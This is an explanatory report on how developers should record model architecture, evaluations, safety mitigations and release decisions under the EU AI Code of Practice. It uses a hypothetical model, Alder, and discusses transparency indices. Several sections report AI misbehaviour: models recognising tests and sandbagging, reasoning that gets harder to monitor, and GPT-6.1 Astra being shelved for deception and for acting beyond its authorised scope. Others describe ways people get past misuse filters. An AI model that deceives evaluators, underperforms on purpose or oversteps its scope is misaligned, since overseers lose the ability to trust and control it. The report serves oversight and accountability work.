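The cluster on the whole system is the most useful for Measure 10.1. It has one element for components, such as models, databases and tools, and another for data flow between them, including outside services, web search and communication between agents. The model cluster adds identifiers, versions, a hash of the weights and the model's lineage, such as the larger model it was distilled from. These elements supplement the inventory for ordinary software, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA updated in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026).

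The working group says its list creates no requirements or standards. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), thinks the list could help companies meet some obligations under the AI Act. The list would also give developers a structure for naming components and versions consistently. But the data-flow element can be just a link or reference, so a complete inventory could still omit the order of steps that exposed the weakness in Alder's assistant.

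*Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a draft that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in July 2026, provides templates for documenting datasets and models. NIST took comments until 16 September and plans to submit the final version to the American committee that contributes to the work of ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies. If that committee proposes it and the international subcommittee accepts it, the usual process of negotiating a standard will begin, though companies will not have to follow the resulting standard.

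NIST defines a model as its architecture and parameters, which excludes the filters that check its output. Its draft leaves whole AI systems to future work because documentation practices for them are "less mature". CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance* reports that the Center, an American advocacy group, had urged NIST to give clearer guidance on systems. NIST replied in effect that there was too little established practice to standardise, and that it had found no principled way to include some system components and exclude others. A developer documenting Alder could follow the NIST template for the model and the G7 list for the assistant, but would still have to write the account of how a message moves through the assistant.

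### What developers publish

Before the EU's documentation duties applied, outsiders could judge developers only by what they made public, and the largest companies had been publishing less about architecture. OpenAI described GPT-3 in a long research paper. Its technical report on GPT-4 covered capabilities, limitations and safety work but omitted the architecture, parameter count, hardware, training compute and dataset construction, as *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) recounts. Information about its later models is spread across system cards, launch posts and web pages.

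The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures this kind of disclosure across companies. Researchers at Stanford and other universities have published three editions since 2023, the latest in December 2025. *What Carries Forward?*, an audit of pre-training disclosure across 17 model families, used the index's indicators in October 2026.

Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, using each company's flagship model as of May 2025. Thirty-four indicators cover the resources that go into a model, such as data and compute, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use after release. Seven companies reported on their own practices, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six from public documents, with help from an AI agent. Two researchers independently scored each indicator and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then contest the results.

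The average was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in any edition, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. These are the results for three of the topics that the Model Documentation Form also covers, as the percentage of indicators each company satisfied:

| Company and model | Model information (4 indicators) | Data properties (5) | Compute (9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
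| DeepSeek, R1 | 75% | 20% | 44% |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 75% | 20% | 22% |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| xAI, Grok 3 | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| OpenAI, o3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 13 | 38% | 15% | 26% |

Only five companies published a detailed description of their model's architecture. Only IBM and Writer disclosed how much compute the final training run used, and ten companies gave no key information on environmental impact. Wan and colleagues add that developers revealed the least about compute for the models thought to have used the most.

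A company can score zero for model information even if it has published some. The indicator for basic properties covers input and output types, size, components and architecture together, so a company that withholds the size gets no credit for the rest. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, gave 39 models an average of 97% for documenting their architecture and properties. The few gaps came from providers that withheld parameter counts. The two studies covered different models, but the definitions probably explain part of the difference, since developers readily publish basic facts but much less often publish a description from which someone could reconstruct the design. The two studies' results are closer for data. MÖVE's average for training and data was 48%, and only 7 of the 39 models had full documentation of how their developers curated the data.

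The average score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but the drop does not measure how much less companies disclosed. The researchers made many of the tests stricter, introduced 55 new indicators and kept only nine unchanged. They also scored some different companies. Companies that write their own reports score considerably higher, and the share of contacted companies that submitted reports fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Some companies did stop disclosing information they had previously shared. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute (6×10^23 operations) in 2024 but not in 2025.

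The scores also don't measure what companies keep in their private files. OpenAI could have a complete internal description of o3 and still score zero. The researchers chose models from before the AI Act's duties took effect in August 2025, so this edition can't show whether those duties have changed anything.

### Trade secrets, security and regulator-only disclosure

Developers have a good commercial reason to withhold a description as detailed as Alder's. Competitors could learn from it which design choices worked and skip the experiments. IBM, for example, told Wan and colleagues that it spent about $2 million searching for the best training settings for its Granite 3 8B model, as much as it spent on the final pre-training run. A competitor that could read those settings would avoid much of the cost of the search.

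Wan and colleagues emphasise that secrecy is a choice, since IBM satisfied every indicator on data and compute. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because IBM's Granite 3 8B cost only about $10 million in total, and IBM has less to lose by explaining it than a frontier company would. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba are better evidence that a major developer can survive without keeping its architecture secret, although they had little left to hide after releasing the weights.

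Another reason developers keep training data secret is that detailed disclosure could help more rights holders sue them. Several already face copyright lawsuits, and Anthropic settled one for $1.5 billion. The lawsuits also show why other people have a legitimate interest in this information.

Security is a stronger reason to withhold details of integration than details of architecture. An attacker would gain much more from knowing that web pages bypass Alder's misuse filter than from knowing that the model has 80 layers. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) reports that developers may cite safety, security and privacy to defend limited transparency, especially for systems in which several agents interact. Still, companies can often disclose useful information without helping attackers. Eight of the 13 companies in the Index disclosed measures against theft of their weights, including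 Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason for withholding other information.

Giving the details only to regulators answers most of these objections. Officials who receive the form must protect trade secrets and keep the information secure, and they may request only the items strictly necessary for their tasks. Competitors learn nothing unless the information leaks. But nobody else can check the regulator's work. If the AI Office misjudges an architecture, or never requests the description, outside researchers have no way to notice. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) similarly objects that private disclosure can't by itself create the trust and accountability that public transparency makes possible.

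How widely each documentation field should be disclosed depends on what it contains. Exact design settings and the path of a message through a product should go only to the AI Office, because disclosing them more widely has an obvious drawback and few members of the public could use them. The case for hiding a model's approximate size is much weaker, because every downstream provider can already learn the range, and a popular model could have thousands of downstream providers.

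Publishing a model's energy use can reveal its training compute. Anyone who knows the type of chip and can estimate how efficiently the developer used it can convert Alder's 23,000 megawatt-hours into roughly 2.4×10^25 operations. On the form itself, national authorities get training compute only to the nearest power of ten, but they get energy use to two significant figures and could use it to estimate the compute more precisely.

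The Code encourages signatories to consider publishing some or all of their documentation. For size and compute, they could start with the rounded figures that national authorities receive, and round the energy figure to match.

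## Recording evaluations so that others can check them

An engineer can check Alder's size from a good description of its architecture, but can't check a test score that way. If the developer writes only that Alder solved 60% of a set of biology tasks, a reader doesn't know which version was tested, how many tasks there were or who decided which answers were right.

### What the rules require

Measure 10.1 covers evaluation strategies as well as results. The Code does not define "strategies", but the items listed in Annex XI, such as criteria and metrics, suggest that the developer should explain why it chose each test and what it counted as success. The developer may use public test protocols or other methods.

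Appendix 3 of the Code's safety chapter sets the standard for the evaluations themselves. Samwald and colleagues list these main requirements:

- Evaluations must have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.
- The developer must draw out, or elicit, the model's full abilities. It must do this at least as skilfully as the people who might misuse the model, and with the tools that the model is likely to have in normal use.
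- The team must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk, and have enough access, computing power and time. For most evaluations, 20 business days would be appropriate.
- Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it counts as similarly safe to one already assessed, or the developer searched early and could not appoint anyone qualified.

These standards apply to the full risk assessment that a signatory carries out before release and after major changes. Between full assessments, signatories run lighter tests, such as automated benchmarks, that do not have to meet the standards. Measure 10.1 does not exempt these tests, so the file should include them and clearly label them as lighter tests. Otherwise, someone who opens the file eight years later could mistake a quick check for a rigorous one.

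The Model Report must include at least five random samples for each evaluation. The AI Office can ask for many more afterwards, and a developer that kept only five could not supply them.

### Internal validity, external validity and reproducibility

Suppose Alder's developer wants to know whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. The developer writes 50 tasks, each describing a virology experiment that failed, and asks Alder to work out why. Alder solves 30 of the tasks.

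In the Code's glossary, a test has internal validity if its results are as accurate as scientifically possible in the test setting and free of methodological flaws that could undermine them. Suppose Alder's training data included 10 of the 50 tasks. Alder solved 9 of those, perhaps from memory, but only 21 of the other 40, or about 53%. To help keep tasks out of training data, test writers can add a canary string to their files, a unique sequence of characters that developers can search for to find and exclude them. The record should state whether the developer searched the training data for the tasks, and give the score with and without any it found.

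External validity means that the results are a suitable guide to how the model behaves outside the test. Alder's tasks describe each failed experiment clearly, but a beginner in a real laboratory might not notice the important symptom or know how to describe it, so the test could overstate how much Alder would help. It could also understate the help, because a real user could return to Alder every day for a month. The developer should list such differences and say which way each probably shifts the result.

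Reproducibility is the ability to get consistent results with the same data, code, methods and conditions. If the AI Office reran Alder's tasks with the developer's code and prompts and again counted 29 passes, the result would be reproducible. If the developer had lost the system prompt and the AI Office counted 19, nobody could tell whether the original score was wrong or the missing prompt had caused the difference. A developer can demonstrate reproducibility by having the test repeated independently, or by securely giving the AI Office enough of the data, code and methods.

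A reproducible result can still be invalid. If Alder memorised some of the answers, it will get the same inflated score every time.

### What a usable record contains

The table shows a record that would let an outsider check Alder's test. Most of its items also appear in STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed the standard, with sample entries, in *STREAM (ChemBio)*.

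| Item | Entry for Alder's test | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Alder 1.0, saved on 4 May, 16 bits per parameter, with a hash of the weights; reduced refusal training, misuse filter off | The score could belong to a weaker or more restricted version than the public one |
| Prompts | Full text of the system prompt and all 50 task prompts | A rerun with other wording could give another score |
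| Tools | Web search and a program that runs code | Readers can't tell whether Alder knew the answers or looked them up |
| Elicitation effort | Two engineers spent 15 days comparing 12 prompts on 20 separate practice tasks | A low score could reflect a lack of effort |
| Compute per attempt | At most 100,000 tokens (about 4×10^16 operations) and 30 minutes | A user with a bigger budget might get better results |
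| Tasks and runs | 50 tasks, one attempt at each | Readers can't calculate the uncertainty |
| Scoring rule | Two virologists, who don't know who wrote each answer, must both accept it; a refusal counts as a failure | The same answers could produce several different scores |
| Raw outputs | All 50 transcripts, with tool calls and graders' notes | Nobody can find grading mistakes |
| Human baseline | 12 virologists with PhDs averaged 70%, with web search and ten hours for the whole test | Readers can't tell whether 60% is high or low |
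| Known flaws | 10 tasks appeared in the training data; 2 have ambiguous wording | Readers will trust the score too much |
| Who ran it | The developer's biology team, 11 to 29 May; an outside evaluator repeated 20 tasks | Readers can't judge expertise or independence |

An evaluation record needs more than the model's name to identify the version tested. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) from SecureBio, an independent tester, covers several variants of one OpenAI model that share a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) but have different safeguards. An early variant without the separate biological filters rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI and then received an updated variant that refused every request. If a record gave the version only as "GPT-6.2 Astra", a reader could not tell which of the two results applied.

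The number of attempts can change a score just as much. If Alder has a 20% chance of solving a task each time it tries, and its attempts are independent, its chance of solving it at least once in five attempts is:

1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67%

In a made-up example, McCaslin and colleagues give a model an average score of 47% under standard conditions. The score rises to 53% with better supporting software, and to 64% when the model also has more computing time and submits the best of five answers. A developer could honestly report 64% or a lower figure. The 64% is more relevant if a malicious user could recognise the right answer among the five, and a lower figure is more relevant if the user could not.

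The score also depends on how refusals are counted. Suppose 8 of Alder's 20 failures were refusals. The developer would report 60% if it counted them as failures, 71% (30 of 42) if it left them out, and 76% if it counted them as passes. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI counted refusals as passes in biology tests to get a cautious upper bound, since a refusal does not show that the model lacked the knowledge. If another model does the grading, the record should name it, because automated graders can favour answers from their own model family.

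The record should also describe the people whose performance set the human baseline, including their qualifications, the time they had and what they could look up. If the experts worked outside their field or had no reason to try hard, the baseline will be too low and the model will seem more dangerous than it is.

The tester's identity matters because the Code's definition of an independent evaluator excludes anyone who depends on the developer financially, operationally or through management. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a system that the AI Office is developing to score outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The Office presented its proposal to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026 and says its views may still change. A developer that records who paid the evaluator,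 who chose the tests and what access the evaluator had can supply the relevant facts whatever the final criteria are.

Recording dates also lets readers question whether evaluators had enough time. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and updated versions on 6 November, and delivered its final report on 13 November. That gave it 15 working days, only about five of them with the updated versions. The Code's 20-day example includes time for designing tests, and SecureBio could reuse some of its own, so the shorter period may have been adequate.

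### Why the number of tasks matters

Fifty tasks are only a sample of all the virology problems that Alder's developer could have chosen. Another 50 would probably have produced a slightly different score. For a pass rate p on n tasks, the usual 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

If Alder passes 30 of 50 tasks, or 300 of 500, the score is 60% both times, but the margins differ:

- 50 tasks: 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) ≈ 0.14, or ±14 percentage points
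- 500 tasks: 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500) ≈ 0.04, or ±4 percentage points

Suppose the developer decided before the test that Alder would need stricter safeguards unless its score was clearly below the expert average of 70%. With 500 tasks, the interval runs from 56% to 64%, so the developer can reasonably conclude that Alder is below that level. With 50 tasks, it runs from 46% to 74%, so Alder might be better than the average expert, and the developer should run more tasks or apply the stricter safeguards. If the record contains only "60%", the manager who approves the release can't tell which case applies and may treat an inconclusive result as a safe one. The experts' average also has a margin of error, so the comparison is even less certain than these figures suggest.

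Small tests also make it hard to show that a new model is no riskier than an old one. Under the Code, a model can count as similarly safe only if its scores on relevant benchmarks are no higher than the older model's, "within a negligible margin of error", apart from minor increases that add no material risk. Suppose Alder's successor passes 35 of the 50 tasks, a gain of 10 points. If the two scores are treated as separate samples, the margin of error on the difference is about ±19 points, so the successor could be anywhere from about 9 points worse than Alder to about 29 points better. A margin that wide is not negligible, so the developer cannot rely on it to dismiss the gain as noise. If the file contains every task result for both models, an analyst can compare them task by task, which usually gives a more precise answer.

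Running the same tasks again does not remove the uncertainty that comes from having few tasks. Suppose Alder always solves the same 30 tasks and always fails the other 20. Ten runs would produce 300 passes in 500 attempts, but the developer would still have tested only 50 tasks, so the margin would remain ±14 points. Repeated runs do show how much a model's answers vary between attempts. The record should therefore give the number of tasks and the number of runs separately.

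The formula fails when a model solves nothing, because the calculated margin is zero. A model that can solve 6% of such tasks would have about a 5% chance of failing all 50 (0.94^50 ≈ 0.05). A result of 0 out of 50 is therefore good evidence only that the true rate is below about 6%. That may not be reassuring if thousands of people can try and a single success could be catastrophic.

Some real tests are smaller than Alder's. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of Bio-Probe, which tests whether a model can predict if an experiment will support a hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics for the test. With 21 right-or-wrong answers, the margin of error could reach 21 points. OpenAI calls the evaluation exploratory, and because the results are unpublished, the model can't have seen them in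 training. But readers need to know that there were only 21 results to judge how far they can rely on the score.

### Keeping the raw outputs

Raw outputs let people correct a score when the answer key is wrong. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave five AI agents 50 unpublished research problems from theoretical physicists. Each problem had a hard-to-guess numerical answer that a computer could check. At first, GPT-6 Astra seemed to have gotten several problems wrong. When the researchers looked more closely and consulted the physicists, they found subtle errors in the physicists' solutions. Once the physicists corrected these, Astra's answers were right in all of those cases. Its final score with web access was 49 out of 50.

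On a 50-task test, each correct answer that a grader marks wrong lowers the score by two percentage points. Such errors make the model look less capable than it is, and in a test of dangerous capabilities they could lead a developer to release it with too few safeguards. If the developer keeps only a list of passes and failures, nobody can find the mistakes later.

Graders tend to look for errors where a strong model appears to have failed, as Chandra and colleagues did, so they may not notice when a wrong answer matches a wrong key. Such a match is unlikely when the answer is a long decimal number, but quite possible in a multiple-choice test. A fair check would therefore also include a random sample of the passes.

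Two other failures in the same study show why recording only a pass or a fail is not enough. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved one problem without web access but produced no valid answer with it, because it repeatedly reached the limit on output length. A record with only the word "fail" would suggest that the model lacked the ability. GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, solved 26 problems without web access but only 21 with it. Most of the difference came from a set of linked problems, in which the model made an early sign error and carried it through. Linked tasks give less information than the same number of separate ones, so the ordinary margin of error is too small for them. A reader can discover that tasks are linked only from the transcripts or from a note about the links.

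Chandra and colleagues documented their test conditions well. They reported the tools, reasoning settings, cost, token use and an eight-hour time limit for most tasks. They stated that they ran the full set only once for each agent in each condition, and disclosed that the wording of two problems left some conventions open. They also published the problems and the test configuration so that others can run the test.

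Transcripts are the easiest part of the evidence to preserve because they take up little storage. GPT-6 Astra processed about 37 million tokens while working on the 50 problems with web access. At roughly four bytes per token, that is about 150 megabytes, much of it repeated text. The heaviest run in the study, by GLM 5.3, would take about 4.5 gigabytes. Rerunning a test years later is harder because the developer also needs a working copy of the model and its software.

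### Signs that the model recognised the test

A model that recognises a test may not behave as it would with a real user. It might follow the rules more carefully, or deliberately perform badly to hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging. The Code treats sandbagging as a form of deception and requires signatories to minimise the risk of it during evaluations.

GPT-6 Astra showed signs of recognising tests often enough to affect how people should interpret its results. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found such signs in 41.1% of the model's samples at high reasoning effort, according to the news site Forkast. OpenAI acknowledges in the model's system card that this awareness limits what its alignment tests can show.

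Suppose Alder's developer runs 100 simulated conversations in which a user asks for something harmful, and Alder refuses in 95 of them. In 40 of the conversations, Alder writes in its reasoning that this is probably a test, and it refuses every time. In the other 60, Alder gives no sign of recognising a test, and it refuses 55 times. The failure rate is 5% overall but about 8% in those 60 conversations, and the second figure may be a better guide to real use.

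Comparing a model's behaviour in conversations that looked more and less like tests may mislead, because those that looked most like tests could have contained the most obviously harmful requests. The developer can investigate by making the tests more realistic and running them again. It should record how it searched for signs that the model knew it was being tested, how many transcripts contained them and what happened to the score when it removed the cues that suggested a test.

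A transcript without such signs doesn't prove that the model was unaware, since a model may not write down everything that influences its answer. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. As reasoning becomes harder to monitor, a low count of suspicious transcripts becomes weaker evidence, so the record should also state whether the evaluators could read the model's full reasoning.

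### The STREAM standard and published reports

STREAM is the most detailed checklist for this kind of record. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it for the model reports that companies publish, and consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It contains 28 criteria in six groups:

- the threat that the test relates to, and which scores would suggest that a dangerous capability is present or absent
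- how the evaluators built and graded the test
- which version they tested, and how they elicited its abilities
- the scores, with their uncertainty and the number of runs
- the human baseline, or a reason for not having one
- how the company interpreted the results, including what would have changed its mind and how long its staff had to consider them

Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so at most 23 apply to any one test. A report earns one point for satisfying a criterion and half a point for partly satisfying it. The information must appear in the report itself, so a company gets no credit for a human baseline that appears only in another paper.

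A high STREAM score does not mean that the evaluation was good or that the model is safe. A company could satisfy every criterion by fully describing a badly designed test, although readers could then see how bad the test was. STREAM's first version also covers only benchmarks, not studies of how much a model helps human participants. For Measure 10.1, STREAM works best as a list of what to record.

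*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025. Two analysts independently assessed most of the tests, all three analysts discussed the results, and the companies had a chance to object. Sixteen of the 23 criteria were at least partly satisfied for at least one test, including eight that were fully satisfied.

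The documentation of individual tests fell well short of this combined best practice. OpenAI at least partly satisfied 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one laboratory test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result for any test was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. Each company included some details that the others left out, so they could improve a good deal by copying one another.

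Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models, which limited what readers could conclude from the results. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, the model scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests, and the differences on the other three were small enough that they could have been due to chance. One of these comparisons was imperfect because the human scores came from a harder version of the test.

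OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test when the models had to choose one correct answer. SecureBio later tested them in its recommended format, which requires choosing all the correct answers, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. The easier format may have hidden an improvement in a potentially dangerous skill. OpenAI had stated which format it used, but readers also needed to know how the format could affect the result.

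None of the three reports satisfied the remaining seven criteria. They gave no example questions, no full account of how the evaluators elicited the models' abilities, and no concrete description of the results that would have changed the company's conclusion.

The study covered only three reports, all from companies that were already among the more open ones, and McCaslin, Reed and Righetti had all helped write the standard they applied. Like the Foundation Model Transparency Index, it measured only what companies published about models from before the AI Act's duties began. Reed and colleagues have the impression that reporting has become more detailed, and some 2026 documents fit that impression. For example, OpenAI stated the size and origin of the Bio-Probe dataset, and SecureBio published the dates of its access and the differences between the versions it tested. But these individual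 examples don't show how the same companies would score on the full standard today.

### When the record itself is dangerous

A full record of testing a model's knowledge of biological weapons could help someone build one. It might contain the questions experts consider most important, the prompts that got past the model's refusals and, if the model did well, correct answers. Transcripts from more capable models could therefore be more harmful.

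This is a strong argument against publishing everything, but the Measure 10.1 records go only to the AI Office, under the Act's confidentiality rules. For public reports, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that companies leave out the sensitive details, give them to an independent third party such as a government AI security institute, and include a statement from that party. In their sample question, they hide the pathogen, the modification and the protocol steps, but readers can still see the type of question and how difficult it is compared with the rest of the test.

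Even a private file is dangerous if someone steals it. A developer can reduce the risk by keeping the scores, settings and sample sizes in the main record and the hazardous transcripts in a separate store that very few people can open. The main record can include a hash of each transcript, so that an authorised reader can confirm years later that nobody has altered it. Destroying the transcripts would be even safer, but then nobody could find grading errors like those in TheoPhysEval.

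Developers can also design tests whose records are less dangerous. In an evaluation that Turner describes, Sequitur Research asked GPT-6.2 Astra to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulation, as stand-ins for dangerous ones. Such a test has weaker external validity, because success with a harmless organism may not carry over to a dangerous one. The developer should record why it expects the results to carry over.

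Third-party statements still require the public to trust that the third party saw the complete record and had the expertise to judge it. A statement that an institute "reviewed the evaluation" is of little use unless it also lists what the institute received and checked.

The danger of disclosure also doesn't explain every gap that Reed and colleagues found. Companies have a plausible security reason to withhold test questions, and security or commercial reasons to withhold elicitation methods. It is much harder to see how an attacker would benefit from a sentence such as "We would have applied stricter safeguards if the model had scored above 70%." A developer can publish that threshold before the test, which makes it harder to change once the score is known.

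## Recording mitigations, decisions and incidents

With only 50 test tasks, Alder's developer could not show that the model was less capable than the average virologist. The developer therefore has to rely on safety mitigations, such as the misuse filter in its chat assistant. The file should show how well the filter works and why managers thought that was good enough.

### Describing a safety mitigation

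Samwald and colleagues give examples of safety mitigations in the Code, from cleaning the training data to limiting access to vetted users. A signatory's mitigations must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", so they have to hold up when people deliberately try to get around them, for example by disguising a request or fine-tuning the model until it stops refusing. The signatory must also account for how it releases the model, because a filter on the developer's servers can't stop people who download the weights and run the model without it.

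The Code prescribes no format for these descriptions. This is a possible entry for Alder's filter, with invented figures:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | A user gets help with making a biological weapon |
| How it works | A small model scores each text from 0 to 1; the server blocks anything that scores 0.8 or more |
| Where it sits | Chat assistant only; it checks the user's message before Alder reads it, and the finished answer before the user sees it |
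| How the developer tested it | 1 to 12 June, message check only: 20,000 harmless messages from an earlier assistant, 1,000 harmful messages by biologists, and 200 harmful messages that outside testers had disguised |
| False-alarm rate | 0.5% (100 of 20,000); 8% for harmless questions about biology (80 of 1,000) |
| Miss rate | 6% for plain harmful messages (60 of 1,000); 35% for disguised ones (70 of 200) |
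| Known gaps | Does not check web pages that Alder reads; does not cover the API; tested only in English |
| Changes | 15 June: launched with a threshold of 0.9. 2 July: threshold lowered to 0.8 after a user got past the filter |

The entry needs both failure rates at the same threshold, because changing the threshold can lower one rate while raising the other. At a threshold of 0.9, the filter might block only 0.1% of harmless messages but miss 15% of the plain harmful ones. If the developer reported the false-alarm rate at 0.9 and the miss rate at 0.8, the filter would look better than it is at either threshold.

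Even a false-alarm rate of 0.5% blocks many harmless messages, because nearly all messages are harmless. If users send 10 million messages a day and 100 of them are harmful, the filter catches about 94 of those and blocks about 50,000 harmless ones. Only about one blocked message in 530 is harmful, so the developer can't treat a block as proof of bad intent. Most of the people the filter inconveniences are asking ordinary questions about biology. If nobody records the developer's reason for starting with the higher threshold, a later manager may raise it again without knowing the consequences.

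The miss rate for disguised messages has a wider margin of error, about 7 percentage points, but it better indicates what a determined attacker could do.

Developers usually combine several mitigations, and the file needs the result of testing them together. Multiplying their separate failure rates can underestimate how many messages get past all of them. Suppose the filter misses 35% of the 200 disguised messages and Alder's refusal training fails on 40, or 20%. If the two failed independently, 7% of the messages (35% × 20%), or 14, would get past both. When the developer tests them together, 28 do, because a disguise that works on the filter often works on Alder too.

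The more a signatory's case for acceptable risk relies on a mitigation, the more thoroughly the signatory must test it. Samwald and colleagues call for tests of whether the mitigation works as planned and how far people have managed to get around it or switch it off. Signatories must also consider how likely the mitigation's effectiveness is to change. For Alder's filter, that could mean repeating the disguise test whenever a new way of fooling such filters becomes public.

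Other mitigations need different measurements:

| Mitigation | What to measure | A gap to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Removing dangerous documents from the training data | The share of dangerous documents left in a sample; the model's later scores on the topic | Web search may supply the same information |
| Training the model to refuse | Harmful requests it answers; harmless requests it refuses | A short fine-tuning run may undo the training |
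| Limiting access to vetted users | Applications approved, rejected and later revoked | A vetted user may share an account |
| Monitoring the model's reasoning | The share of known bad cases that the monitor catches | The model may stop reasoning in readable text |

Some mitigations also affect the evidence about a model's behaviour. Samwald and colleagues mention that training a model on examples of bad behaviour can make that behaviour harder to spot later.

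Developers can publish part of this material. In 2025, OpenAI planned to release Safeguards Reports with its new models, describing its safety measures and assessing how well they worked, according to the technology news site The Decoder. A public version of Alder's entry could include the failure rates but should leave out the threshold and any open gaps that would help an attacker.

### Where security mitigations belong

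Security mitigations fall under the Code's Commitment 6 and belong in the Model Report, not in the detailed descriptions. Samwald and colleagues ask the signatory to state a Security Goal, which specifies the kinds of attacker it intends to stop, and to explain how its measures achieve that goal. If the signatory replaces a measure listed in the Code, it must show that the alternative achieves the same objective.

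The two sets of records still overlap. The third paragraph of Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep track of measures and key decisions for mitigating systemic risk, and the Code's glossary counts security as part of systemic risk mitigation. If Alder's developer decides to let 50 more engineers work directly with the weights, it should be able to show who approved this and why.

A model less capable than one anyone can download is exempt from Commitment 6, because an attacker would gain little by stealing it. Its developer still has to describe the safety mitigations.

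### Keeping track of key decisions

Signatories may compile their records of key decisions on request, so they can leave the evidence in meeting minutes, emails and code repositories until the AI Office asks for it. By then the evidence may be gone, for example if a company deletes chat messages after 90 days and the engineer who lowered a filter's threshold has left. A short index with a date, a one-sentence summary and a link for each key decision would prevent most such losses.

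Signatories must also be able to justify the methods they use to comply with the Code. Samwald and colleagues distinguish best practice, which developers of comparable models accept as the best approach at the time, from the state of the art, which goes beyond it. They expect signatories to need at least the state of the art in many cases, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. New methods are also acceptable.

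For the filter, Alder's developer could write: "In June we tested four filters on the same 200 disguised messages. A keyword list missed 150, two published filters missed 82 and 91, and ours missed 70." This is much more useful than "we use a state-of-the-art filter". The date matters too, because one of the best methods in June may be ordinary by December.

The most important decision to document is whether to release the model. In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company confirmed the decision on 28 September. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back. The decision had a commercial cost. Gangwar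 (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help.

The table compares some public facts about the decision with what a regulator would want in the full record. The evidence in the second row comes from *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026).

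| Part of the record | Public facts | What the full record should add |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | OpenAI would not release the model | The date of the decision, and whether staff could still use the model |
| Evidence | It did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, on staying within its authorised scope and on reporting its own actions | Scores, margins of error, versions tested and transcripts |
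| Standard | The model "didn't quite meet the bar" | The scores it needed, and when the company set them |
| Alternatives | OpenAI dropped the planned October launch | Why it rejected options such as a limited release or extra monitoring |
| People | Jain explained the decision | Who recommended it, who approved it and who disagreed |
| What came next | SecureBio received a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, for testing in late October | Whether the successor passed the two evaluations that GPT-6.1 Astra had failed |

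When OpenAI set its standard greatly affects what we can conclude from its decision. If it fixed the required scores before the tests, it was enforcing its own rule at some disadvantage to itself. If it chose the standard after seeing the results, other managers might have reached a different conclusion from the same evidence.

The record should also name the people involved in each decision and state their roles. The Code divides responsibility for systemic risk into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets these roles and provides a checklist for assigning them. Under the arrangement the Code presumes adequate, the executive who supports and monitors risk management must not also run research or product development. Readers can check this separation only if the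 record gives names and positions.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommended safeguards, the company's leadership approved or rejected the recommendations, and a board committee oversaw those decisions. A good record of this process would include every recommendation that leadership rejected, with the reason. OpenAI changed its safety controls in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, so a decision record should also identify the rules in force at the time.

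Where to file a decision not to release a model depends on whether the model counts as new. If GPT-6.1 Astra was an upgrade of GPT-6 Astra without a new pre-training run, the Commission would regard them as one model, and the decision would belong in that model's file. If it was a new model that never reached the market, it may not need a file, but the decision would still be good evidence of how OpenAI applies its Framework.

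### Connecting the evidence to the decision

A decision record can list a lot of evidence without showing why it supports the decision. A safety case shows this with a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Industries such as nuclear power and railways have long relied on safety cases.

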